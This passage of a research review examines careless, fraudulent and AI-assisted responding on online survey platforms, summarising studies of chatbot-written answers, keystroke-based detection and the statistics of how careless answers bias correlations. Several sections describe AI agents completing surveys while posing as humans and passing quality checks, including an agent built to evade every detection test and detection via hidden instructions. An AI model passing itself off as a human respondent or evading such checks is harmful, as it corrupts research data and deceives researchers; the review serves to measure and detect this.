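Recruiting workers with good records did not solve the problem either. In November 2024, Kay surveyed 600 Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval rates above 95%. Again, 26 pairs were significantly positive. The filters removed 61% of these workers, a larger share than in the open sample. Among the remaining workers, seven pairs were still significantly positive, and only the Democrat and Republican pair was significantly negative. The other 19 correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.20. The filters removed much of the distortion but did not restore the negative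 correlations that attentive people produce.

*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a 2026 paper, suggests that approval rates are a poor guide to answer quality because academic researchers are generally expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor their answers. A careless worker can therefore keep a high approval rate for years.

To estimate how many people were careless, which a sample-wide correlation can't show, Kay also correlated each person's own answers across the pairs. The correlation was positive for 48% of the open Mechanical Turk sample, 43% of the workers with good records, 1% of the Connect sample and nobody on Prolific. Someone clicking at random would get a positive correlation about half the time, so the share of Mechanical Turk workers who weren't reading may have been well above 48%.

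Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. In the open Mechanical Turk sample, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about which language they spoke. Everyone on Connect said no, as did 92% on Prolific. A person who skims or doesn't know English well might well answer "English", but the survey can't rule out that software gave some of the answers.

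Kay concluded that researchers should stop using Mechanical Turk. That seems right for unfiltered samples in 2024, and it probably holds for samples that rely on approval rates and a few common checks. But not every worker there was useless. Douglas and colleagues recruited one of their Mechanical Turk samples through CloudResearch, a service that admits only workers on its approved list and blocks suspicious locations. In that sample, 62% of participants were high-quality, compared with 26% in the sample recruited without the service, although both had the same minimum approval rate.

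### The claim that 2.6% were human

Webb and Tangney ran a mental-health questionnaire on Mechanical Turk and concluded that only 14 of their 529 respondents were valid, describing these as the only human beings in the sample. They acknowledged that this was not an assessment of all Mechanical Turk data, but many readers took it as one.

Most of the 529 never completed the questionnaire. Cuskley and Sulik count 193 who were ineligible, 136 who failed a quiz on the consent form and 44 who abandoned the task. None of this is evidence of bots. The quiz failures do suggest inattention, but the 40% failure rate is within the range for in-person studies, where roughly 25% to 45% of participants fail to understand parts of a consent form. Excluding these three groups leaves 156 people, and 14 of 156 is 9%.

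Even 9% is very low. Sixteen of the 156 respondents clicked straight through to payment, and another 16 failed attention checks. Webb and Tangney rejected most of the others because of their response times or what they wrote. They asked for ten sentences in answer to questions like "Who are you?" and treated statements that recurred across respondents as suspicious. Cuskley and Sulik object that the recurring statements included plans to get married or buy a car, which one would expect from people in their early twenties.

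They also criticize the study's design. It took up to 50 minutes and, by their estimate, paid about $6, while common advice is to keep online surveys to 5–15 minutes. Bored participants may have rushed or written silly answers. Another reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, argues that Webb and Tangney's own choices lowered the quality of their data.

Both replies are right that the 2.6% shouldn't be used as an estimate for the platform. Cuskley and Sulik are less convincing when they put the burden of data quality on researchers. Kay's survey took under ten minutes and paid a slightly higher hourly rate, and the data were still terrible. Better design might have saved some of Webb and Tangney's sample, but probably not most of it.

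Bots are also an unlikely source of the bad answers. *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* reports four studies over five years on Mechanical Turk, Lucid (a survey marketplace) and other platforms, and attributes most of the bad data to fraudulent human users outside the United States. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, calls the alarm over bots "a bit of a mass hysteria." CloudResearch sells screening that blocks suspect workers, so Litman has a commercial interest in this explanation.

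If this explanation is correct, part of what researchers call carelessness is dishonesty about location, perhaps combined with poor English. These people might try hard and still fail the checks. Checking where people are would help, but paying more or shortening the survey would do little.

### Why the estimates differ

How common careless answers are depends heavily on the platform. After removing the three outliers from their meta-analysis, Jones and colleagues found a rate of 10.9% in studies on Mechanical Turk and 5.2% in studies elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant with the outliers included. Studies that gave the same survey to several samples provide better evidence. In *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, Connect and Prolific scored high on the index, the survey panel Forthright and CloudResearch's filtered Mechanical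 Turk sample scored in the middle, and Lucid and unfiltered Mechanical Turk scored low.

Screening is more likely than pay to be the main cause of the gap between platforms, because Connect and Prolific regularly check their participants and Amazon did little of this. Douglas and colleagues paid $0.96 on Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific alike, and Kay also paid the same amount on every platform. Pay probably has some effect within a platform, since Douglas and colleagues cite research in which better-paid Mechanical Turk workers gave better data. Mechanical Turk's low prices were also partly misleading. Douglas and colleagues spent $4.36 per high-quality participant there, compared with $1.90 on Prolific.

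The evidence conflicts on whether people answer less carefully on phones. According to the nine-sample comparison, about 70% of people on Lucid and Forthright answered on mobile devices, compared with under 10% elsewhere, and this may explain much of the lower data quality on those two platforms. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, a 2025 study, found that attentiveness differed between platforms but not between devices. People on Lucid may differ from people on Prolific in many ways besides the device they use.

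Jones and colleagues found no relationship between a study's length and its rate of carelessness. This seems to contradict *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* (2025), which reviews evidence that motivation and attention fall as surveys get longer. But the null result is weak, because only 16 studies reported their length and none took more than 32 minutes on average.

Among the 32 studies with enough information, Jones and colleagues found higher rates of careless answering in those with more check questions, since each question is another chance to fail. Using more kinds of check made no clear difference. Studies with one kind flagged 8.5% of people, and studies with several flagged 9.3%. More recent data confirm that different checks flag different people. *Assessment of Survey Data Quality* (2026), which compared online platforms and university participant pools every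 year from 2021 to 2024, found that the correlations between its quality measures were often below 0.17. Two researchers who surveyed the same people with different checks could therefore disagree about how many were careless and which ones they were.

The effect of the year is less clear. Jones and colleagues found no trend across the studies they pooled, but they also cite research that followed Mechanical Turk from 2015 to 2019 and found a sharp rise in improbable and inconsistent answers. Both could be true if workers learned to recognize the usual checks, because the failure rate on those checks could then stay flat for years while the data got worse. In the 2025 study of mobile data collection, Mechanical Turk workers did reasonably well on common attention checks, but most failed a less familiar test built on answers that attentive people rarely give.

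## How common AI-written and automated answers are

Some Mechanical Turk respondents said they were a large language model, and Kay could not tell whether they were careless people or software. Other researchers have used classifiers, typing records and donated chat histories to estimate chatbot use, and their estimates range from 0% to 84% of a sample.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from studies measuring different things. Some count people who have ever consulted a chatbot, some count AI-written answers to a single task, and others look for surveys that software completed on its own.

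### A summarizing task in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. Cheating on this task is tempting because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. To detect AI-written summaries, they trained a classifier on 320 summaries they had ChatGPT write and on human summaries of the same abstracts that another study had collected before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labeled about 99% of test summaries correctly.

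They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% chance of coming from a chatbot, and 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% chance. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from using two different thresholds and doesn't account for sampling error. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records gave the estimate some support. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five human. This is a small test, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still get all five right about 13% of the time. Stronger support came from the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of them to a chatbot.

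Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) moved the task to Prolific in a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They collected 161 summaries and estimated that 33% to 35% came from chatbots, depending on how they turned a classifier's output into a count. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of those without. If that 9% consisted entirely of false alarms, and the classifier made them at the same rate on all human summaries, correcting for them with the Rogan-Gladen formula would lower the estimate to about 27%.

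The researchers then tested ways to discourage chatbot use in an experiment with 720 workers. Some workers saw a direct request not to use a chatbot, and some had to work from an image of the abstract or on a page that blocked pasting. The direct request and the image together cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people to summarize "in your own words" made no clear difference. Of the 31 workers whose records showed the strongest signs of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it afterwards.

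### Self-reports and typing records

Surveys that ask people about their own chatbot use have the same problem with honesty. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero. Roughly a third said they had used a chatbot on open-ended questions, though fewer than 10% did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. This figure of a third resembles the summarizing result only by coincidence, because it counts everyone who had used a chatbot at least once, on any survey.

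Researchers can use typing records to detect copied answers without relying on participants to admit copying. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants in 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% had apparently got their answers from elsewhere, even though the studies used deterrents. Some of them may have had help from another person, since this group was more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant.

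Pasting alone is weaker evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of the people in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some respondents' answers revealed that they had used AI, including one that read, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

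Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter rule in a five-minute survey about drones. They flagged participants who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from outside it, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using a chatbot. The rule flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people. In two more Prolific groups of 50, the rule flagged one person in a longer survey and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot.

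In both of these typing studies, people who used outside help also seemed careless. Asher and colleagues found that these people scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants on some measures but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check that current chatbots answered easily, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading. A test for chatbot text could therefore help find careless ratings in the same submission.

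### What donated chat histories show

All of these studies infer chatbot use from indirect signs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined workers' chats directly. For an earlier study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week had donated their chat histories. The researchers invited them to upload their Prolific records too, which list when each task began and ended. Usable records from 408 workers covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

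For each submission, the researchers checked whether the worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing the study. Workers had done so in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. The researchers then used an AI model to assess whether ChatGPT's messages contained material that could answer any part of the study. The model identified such material in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.3%.

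A researcher who labeled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand agreed with the model on 88 of them. The model may have mislabeled some submissions, but even if ChatGPT had helped with every overlapping submission, the overall rate would be only 1.76%.

Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a single use in more than three years was enough to be counted. Only 13.5% used it on at least 2% of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions, or about 217 each. Without them, the overall rate falls to 0.4%. The researchers found no increase over time.

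In most of the assisted submissions, the worker used ChatGPT for only part of the task. In 40% of them, the worker sent it a single message. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. Probably fewer than 1% of individual answers therefore came from ChatGPT.

In about 53% of ChatGPT-assisted submissions, workers used it to help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and in 55% they used it to help with something subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Comparing two AI responses calls for an answer that is both fixed-format and subjective. But data-labelling contractors work under different conditions from Prolific participants, so their rate of ChatGPT use could be quite different.

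### What the histories could miss

The histories covered only ChatGPT, but 76.5% of the workers said they used another chatbot more than once a month. If they used other chatbots on studies as often as ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate would be about 2%. To reach the one-third rate found in the summarizing task, the use missing from the histories would have to be more than 30 times the use they recorded. Studying only weekly ChatGPT users raises the estimate, since people who rarely use chatbots presumably use them less on studies too.

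Self-selection is a more serious problem. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers who uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. But everyone in that comparison had already donated a chat history. Only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study had completed it and donated one. Someone who hands most of their work to a chatbot has a good reason to refuse to share their chat history, and anyone who refused was left out of the comparison.

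The count also includes help that a study allowed or even required, because the researchers usually couldn't see the study's rules. They also couldn't confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for chatbot use. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. Only some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference between the average counts estimates the share of workers who had used it. That estimate was 14.2%, not clearly different from the 11.3% who said so directly.

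Both figures look too low. In a follow-up with 500 of these workers, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of weekly users had used it on a study, as in the donated histories, the share among all workers would be at least 43%, though the donors may have had unusually long histories and so more chances to use it. Many people may also have forgotten a single chat from two years earlier, and a list experiment's anonymity doesn't help them remember.

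### How the estimates fit together

| Source | What the figure counts | Platform and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) | Summaries | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) | Summaries, with no deterrent | Prolific, 2023 | 33% to 35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, as reported by Zulkey | People who say they have ever used a chatbot on written answers | Prolific, reported 2024 | About a third |
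| Asher and colleagues | Participants in three studies | Prolific, May to July 2025 | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants in one short survey | Both platforms, July to August 2025 | 8% (Prolific), 84% (Mechanical Turk) |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | People who say they have ever used AI on a study | Prolific, July 2026 | 11% to 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, histories | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever used it on a study | Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | 68% |
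| Sehgal and colleagues, histories | All submissions by those users | Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | 1.0% |

A high rate of ever-use, a high rate on one tempting task and a low rate overall can all be correct. Suppose two in every 100 studies ask for a long summary, and a third of workers use a chatbot on those. On the other 98, one worker in 300 does. The rate across all submissions is then

(2 × 1/3 + 98 × 1/300) / 100 ≈ 1%

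Suppose each worker completes 200 of these studies. The share who have used a chatbot at least once will be a third if the same people use one every time, and about 90% if everyone decides separately in each study. The 68% in the donated histories falls between these figures.

The 9% from Asher and colleagues is harder to reconcile with 1%, because it comes from three studies and a fairly large sample. But those studies asked for written answers, which many Prolific studies don't. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) rates text-heavy tasks as the most exposed and supervised or identity-checked settings as less exposed. Several percent seems realistic for a Prolific survey with open-ended questions, and one or two percent for an average study there, though neither rate would have been safe to assume on Mechanical Turk.

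### Payment for AI-assisted work

Prolific and Mechanical Turk explicitly banned the use of AI to complete tasks, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Workers on Prolific seem to have lost almost no pay for breaking the ban. In the donated histories, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. Among the AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 in which the chat included the study's instruction not to use AI, and researchers paid for all 60.

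The researchers may have noticed and approved the answers anyway, since academics can pay for an answer and still drop it from the analysis. Xu and Malkin, for instance, paid every participant, including those they suspected. But workers see only the payment, so they have little reason to stop.

Prolific's optional detector for chatbot answers wouldn't have caught much of this work either. It screens only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer.

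### Surveys with nobody answering

Automated respondents are a separate problem, and two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about them. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. To look for AI agents, they used an automated check of the environment in which each respondent took the survey. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform.

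Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers tested the check before the study on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, and it made no mistakes. A test on 124 people can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, so the low rates in the study could consist entirely of false alarms. The greater danger is that the check missed some agents, because the 125 test surveys came from only five AI systems, and a system designed to avoid the check might have passed.

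Even on Mechanical Turk, most of the detected respondents probably weren't chatbots. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that Gordon and colleagues tested on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that the bad answers came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. They also found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help.

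Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported much higher numbers in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that flagged many agents but very few people. One test checked for pasted text and for unnatural typing speed or rhythm. Others used hidden instructions that only software would normally read, or questions that an AI can answer but most people can't. The table shows how many respondents failed the typing test and how many failed at least one of the five.

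| Sample | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

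The rate on Prolific was not statistically different from the rate among people tested in person. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, therefore goes too far in taking these results as confirmation that AI bots have significantly penetrated all the major platforms. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for the 2.4% false-alarm rate puts the share of agents at about 4% on Prolific, 9% on Connect and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

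Even the corrected figures probably include many human participants. Research assistants ran the in-person sessions, but people at home could look up or paste answers, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could make them fail the checks. Someone who copies a question into a chatbot may also copy the hidden instructions without seeing them.

Differences in what the tests detect could explain most of the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues' main check looks for surveys completed with no person present, while the five tests also catch some people who get help from AI. Both sets of results could be right if most of the failures outside Mechanical Turk came from people. Running both sets of tests on the same respondents would show whether they did.

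Respondents who failed the tests also expressed different opinions from those who passed. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Including respondents who failed raised the Mechanical Turk average from 1.22 to 2.33.

### The dispute over Westwood's agent

Much of the alarm about automated respondents began in 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete a survey convincingly and pass standard quality checks. He called such agents a potential existential threat to online surveys. Westwood and Frederick later reported evidence of AI use on one platform, based on typing speed and pasting.

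Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this work fails to distinguish three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and agents that operate by themselves inside a managed platform. The last kind would need a credible account history and would have to avoid checks that compare behavior across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that Westwood and Frederick apparently used none of the known methods for reducing chatbot help before measuring it. The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues posted it themselves.

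They are right that a demonstration of what an agent can do is little evidence of how many are in use. Their point about deterrents is weaker. Asher and colleagues found a rate of about 9% even with deterrents, and chatbot use in the summarizing experiment was still about 16% when direct requests and images were used to deter it.

Prolific has a financial stake in this argument. It funded the study by Gordon and colleagues and built the check they used. Gordon and one other author work for Prolific, and a third author, Rothschild, used to advise it. Gordon and Rothschild also signed the reply to Westwood. Prolific's chief executive cited the results in a letter, Bradley (2026), *The AI agent debate in online research*, and used the same letter to advertise a guarantee to refund customers twice the cost of any response from an AI agent.

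Westwood declined an invitation to join the Prolific study and told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its claims, because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to the check. The criticism is fair, although Westwood has also refused to release code. CloudResearch puts genuine AI agents at less than 0.1% on its own platform, and it also sells protection against them.

The commercial interest makes independent evidence important, and there is some for Prolific. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, found a failure rate on Prolific close to that of people tested in person. Gordon and Rothschild were also among the researchers who estimated in 2025 that a third of summaries on Prolific came from chatbots, a result unfavorable to the company. The claim of at most 1% on the other platforms has less independent support.

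Agents may be rare partly because they are expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues never detected an agent they had commissioned from a designer who knew all their tests and could practice on the survey. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Its running costs would have to fall by about 84% to break even. Tchernichovski and Jacoby are not reassured by the expense, given how quickly AI has become cheaper, although anyone running such an agent would still need accounts that the platform accepted.

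## Why careless answers are not random noise

Psychologists who recruited participants online often assumed that larger samples would cancel out careless answers. In *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health*, Donegan and Gillan (2022) admit that they once did too. They later abandoned an entire dataset from more than 500 Mechanical Turk workers and came to think that bad data can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse a relationship between variables.

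Careless answers can bias results for two separate reasons. People who aren't reading fall into habits that favor particular answers. Even perfectly random clicks have an average, which usually differs from the average of the people who read the question.

### What people do instead of answering

Very little careless answering is statistically random. Schroeders and colleagues point out that people can't produce truly random sequences. Some repeat a pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5, while others choose the same option every time. According to *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), a common explanation for inconsistent answers is that people read the first statement in a set carefully and then answer the rest the same way. If so, their first answer is honest, but they repeat it for statements they haven't read.

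Many careless people agree with whatever statement they are given. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire about sustainable development, with one item that told them to mark "Neutral". Of the 126 who marked something else, 122 (97%) chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree", compared with the half or so expected if they had answered at random.

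Ertuna and colleagues attribute this to a habit of agreeing without reading. Some of these students may instead have been repeating their previous answer, since their longest run of identical answers averaged 15, compared with 9 for everyone else. Attentive students also agreed strongly with many of the statements, so repeating answers would skew the errors toward agreement too.

A person who agrees with everything may still have read the text. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, describe a theory in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and only afterwards consider whether to reject it. The second step takes effort, so a tired or unmotivated person may stop after the first.

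Some people guess what the questionnaire is about and answer according to that guess. If the instructions mention burnout, a careless employee may assume that every statement describes burnout and answer the cheerful ones backwards. Nieto and colleagues show the effect on a ten-statement scale with scores from 10 to 40. If people answer the five negatively worded statements backwards, someone with a true score of 36 ends up with 25, and so does someone with a true score of 14. The error is −11 for the first person and +11 for the second, so it depends on the true score and isn't random.

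Careless people's answers often average near the middle of a scale, because some choose the middle option and others click at random. This shifts the overall average whenever attentive people's average is higher or lower. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) gives the example of job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Most people like their jobs and score well above 4, so careless workers, who average about 4, make the workforce look less satisfied than it is.

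The order of the options also matters. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 11,114 American adults who had signed themselves up for online surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 43% said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, and 34% when it came second. If the whole gap came from people who click the first option whatever it says, they made up 9% of the sample. Across 13 questions the average gap was 7 points.

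Pollsters can deal with this habit fairly well by showing each order to half the sample, so that clicks on the first option split about evenly between two answers. Changing the order doesn't correct for people who look for the positive answer wherever it is.

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found many people of this kind in an earlier Pew study of more than 60,000 interviews. Among the respondents they classed as bogus, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he had tried to repeal. Their definition of "bogus" included anyone who approved of everything, so these figures are partly circular. But even with those people excluded, 71% of respondents who repeatedly wrote irrelevant answers approved of the law, as did 80% of those who took the survey more than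 once. A Kaiser Family Foundation poll from the same period found 50% public support for the law.

These people may have thought they were doing market research, since some answered open-ended political questions with remarks like "Great product". The pattern of approving everything persisted in a follow-up experiment that randomized the order of the options, so these respondents were choosing positive answers on purpose.

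### Why people take shortcuts

The usual explanation for these habits comes from the political psychologist Jon Krosnick, who called the behavior satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". According to Ertuna and colleagues, answering well requires a person to read the question, recall whatever is relevant, form a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Someone who is unable or unwilling to do all this settles for an answer that seems acceptable. In the extreme case, the person skips the first three steps and just clicks an option.

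On this view, carelessness should rise as a questionnaire gets longer or harder. Ertuna and colleagues cite research in which people answered faster and varied their answers less as they went on. Their own data fit the prediction about difficulty. Six of the 36 statements in their main scale were worded in the opposite direction, so readers had to notice a negation. All six were among the ten statements that careless answers distorted most. Comparing two long chatbot responses takes far more work than agreeing with a sentence, so raters should take even more shortcuts when they do it.

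Satisficing also explains why people who share no information make the same mistakes. They all want to save effort, and the easiest options are the same for everyone: the first one, the last one they used, or "yes".

Some people answer carelessly more often than others. Studies reviewed in *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* found less carelessness among people who are agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. The paper also analyzes data from about 24,000 Chinese university students who filled in four mental-health questionnaires, measuring carelessness as the share of questions a student answered in under two seconds. With the other factors held constant, this share was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower for women than for men, and about 12 to 16 points higher for students with a master's-level education than for those with an associate degree.

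Some of these quick answers were probably honest. A fast reader with no symptoms can recognize a short question about insomnia and truthfully click "none" in under two seconds. It would also be odd if master's students were really the most careless. But if carelessness differs between groups, it will distort comparisons between them as well as the overall average.

### Copied answers share their mistakes

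Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents what they would like "elected leaders in Washington" to get done, and 176 answers were copied from websites. About two-thirds of these came from biographies of George Washington. The respondents had apparently typed the question into a search engine, whose first two results were about him, and copied what they found. They didn't need to coordinate to make the same mistake, because they all used the same tool.

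Chatbots can have the same effect, and their answers are much harder to spot. Two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot get answers from one model with one set of leanings, even if the wording differs. Mercer reports that about 1% of the written answers in the 2024 survey probably came from AI, and that these had a distinct, often overly formal style. This is only weak evidence that chatbot answers resemble one another, because the count would have missed any that sounded like an ordinary person. Their common source is a stronger reason to expect shared errors.

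A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a large sample. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors in any two answers. Then n answers reduce the error as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, 200 answers count as 200 independent answers. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 9.6, and 2,000 answers count as just under 10. However large the sample, it never counts as more than 1/ρ independent answers. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, but it is a fairly weak correlation, and two answers from one chatbot could easily be more strongly correlated.

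That leaves people who click at random, independently of everyone else.

### How random clicking creates a correlation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with more psychiatric symptoms do worse at a simple game. Participants rate about 20 symptoms from 0 to 4, and the researcher averages the ratings. In each round of the game, participants choose between two options, and their score is the share of correct choices. Among people who pay attention, symptoms and accuracy are unrelated. Most of them are healthy and can play the game, so they average 0.5 on symptoms and 0.9 on accuracy.

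One participant in ten clicks at random throughout. Random clicks on a scale from 0 to 4 average 2.0, and random choices between two options are right half the time, so the careless participants look both ill and bad at the game. Within the careless group, symptom scores and game performance are also unrelated, because each click is independent of the rest.

Combining the two groups produces a strong negative correlation between symptoms and accuracy, because most participants report few symptoms and have high accuracy, while a cluster of careless participants reports many symptoms and has low accuracy.

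The covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, splits into three parts. If p is the careless share, then

Cov(X, Y) = (1 − p) × Cov(attentive) + p × Cov(careless) + p(1 − p) × (difference in means on X) × (difference in means on Y)

Each difference is the careless group's average minus the attentive group's. In the example both within-group covariances are zero, which leaves

0.10 × 0.90 × (2.0 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.054

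The whole sample averages 0.65 for symptoms and 0.86 for accuracy. The typical attentive person is 0.15 below the symptom average and 0.04 above the accuracy average, and the product of these two differences is −0.006. The typical careless person is 1.35 above the symptom average and 0.36 below the accuracy average, which gives −0.486. Weighting the two products by 90% and 10% and adding them gives −0.054 again. About nine-tenths of that total comes from the careless tenth of the sample.

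A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations in the attentive and careless groups are 0.5 and 0.3 for symptoms, and 0.05 and 0.1 for accuracy. Pooling the groups gives standard deviations of about 0.66 for symptoms and 0.13 for accuracy, because the difference between the group means adds to the spread. The correlation is then about −0.62, which would be a remarkably strong result in psychology, but here it reflects only who was paying attention.

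Even a small share of careless people can produce a false correlation, about −0.47 when 5% are careless and −0.29 when 2% are. Careless answers can also reverse a real correlation. If the attentive group had a true correlation of +0.3, meaning that people with more symptoms were slightly better at the game, the pooled correlation with 10% careless people would be about −0.54.

Recruiting more people makes the researcher more likely to report the false result. Suppose carelessness creates a false correlation of only −0.1. It will reach conventional statistical significance about one time in six with 100 participants, and almost nine times in ten with 1,000. The larger sample reduces the uncertainty around the correlation without changing its size.

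The effect occurs only if careless and attentive people have different averages on both measures. If attentive people also averaged 2.0 on symptoms, the last part of the formula would be zero. The danger is therefore greatest for questions on which most people give low or high answers, because random clicking averages out near the middle of the scale. Earlier work on how much carelessness a study can tolerate used simulations, whose results depend on the designs the researchers chose. In *How much carelessness is too much?*, Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons (2024) derived mathematical expressions for the bias instead.

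### The effect in real data

Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, tested whether this happens in online psychiatry research. They recruited 186 people on Mechanical Turk and 200 on Prolific. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, worry and related traits, then played a game in which they had to learn by trial and error which of three options paid out most often. Each questionnaire included a bogus item, and 85 people (22%) gave an impossible or very improbable answer to at least one.

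The table compares these 85 people with the 301 others. It also shows the share of the sample who scored high enough to suggest a clinical disorder, before and after the researchers removed the 85.

| Questionnaire | Average, attentive | Average, careless | Above clinical cutoff, everyone | Above clinical cutoff, attentive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypomania | 3.9 | 10.2 | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Depression | 4.8 | 10.7 | 17.4% | 9.3% |
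| Anxiety | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Inability to feel pleasure | 8.0 | 10.8 | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Worry | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.3% | 7.0% |

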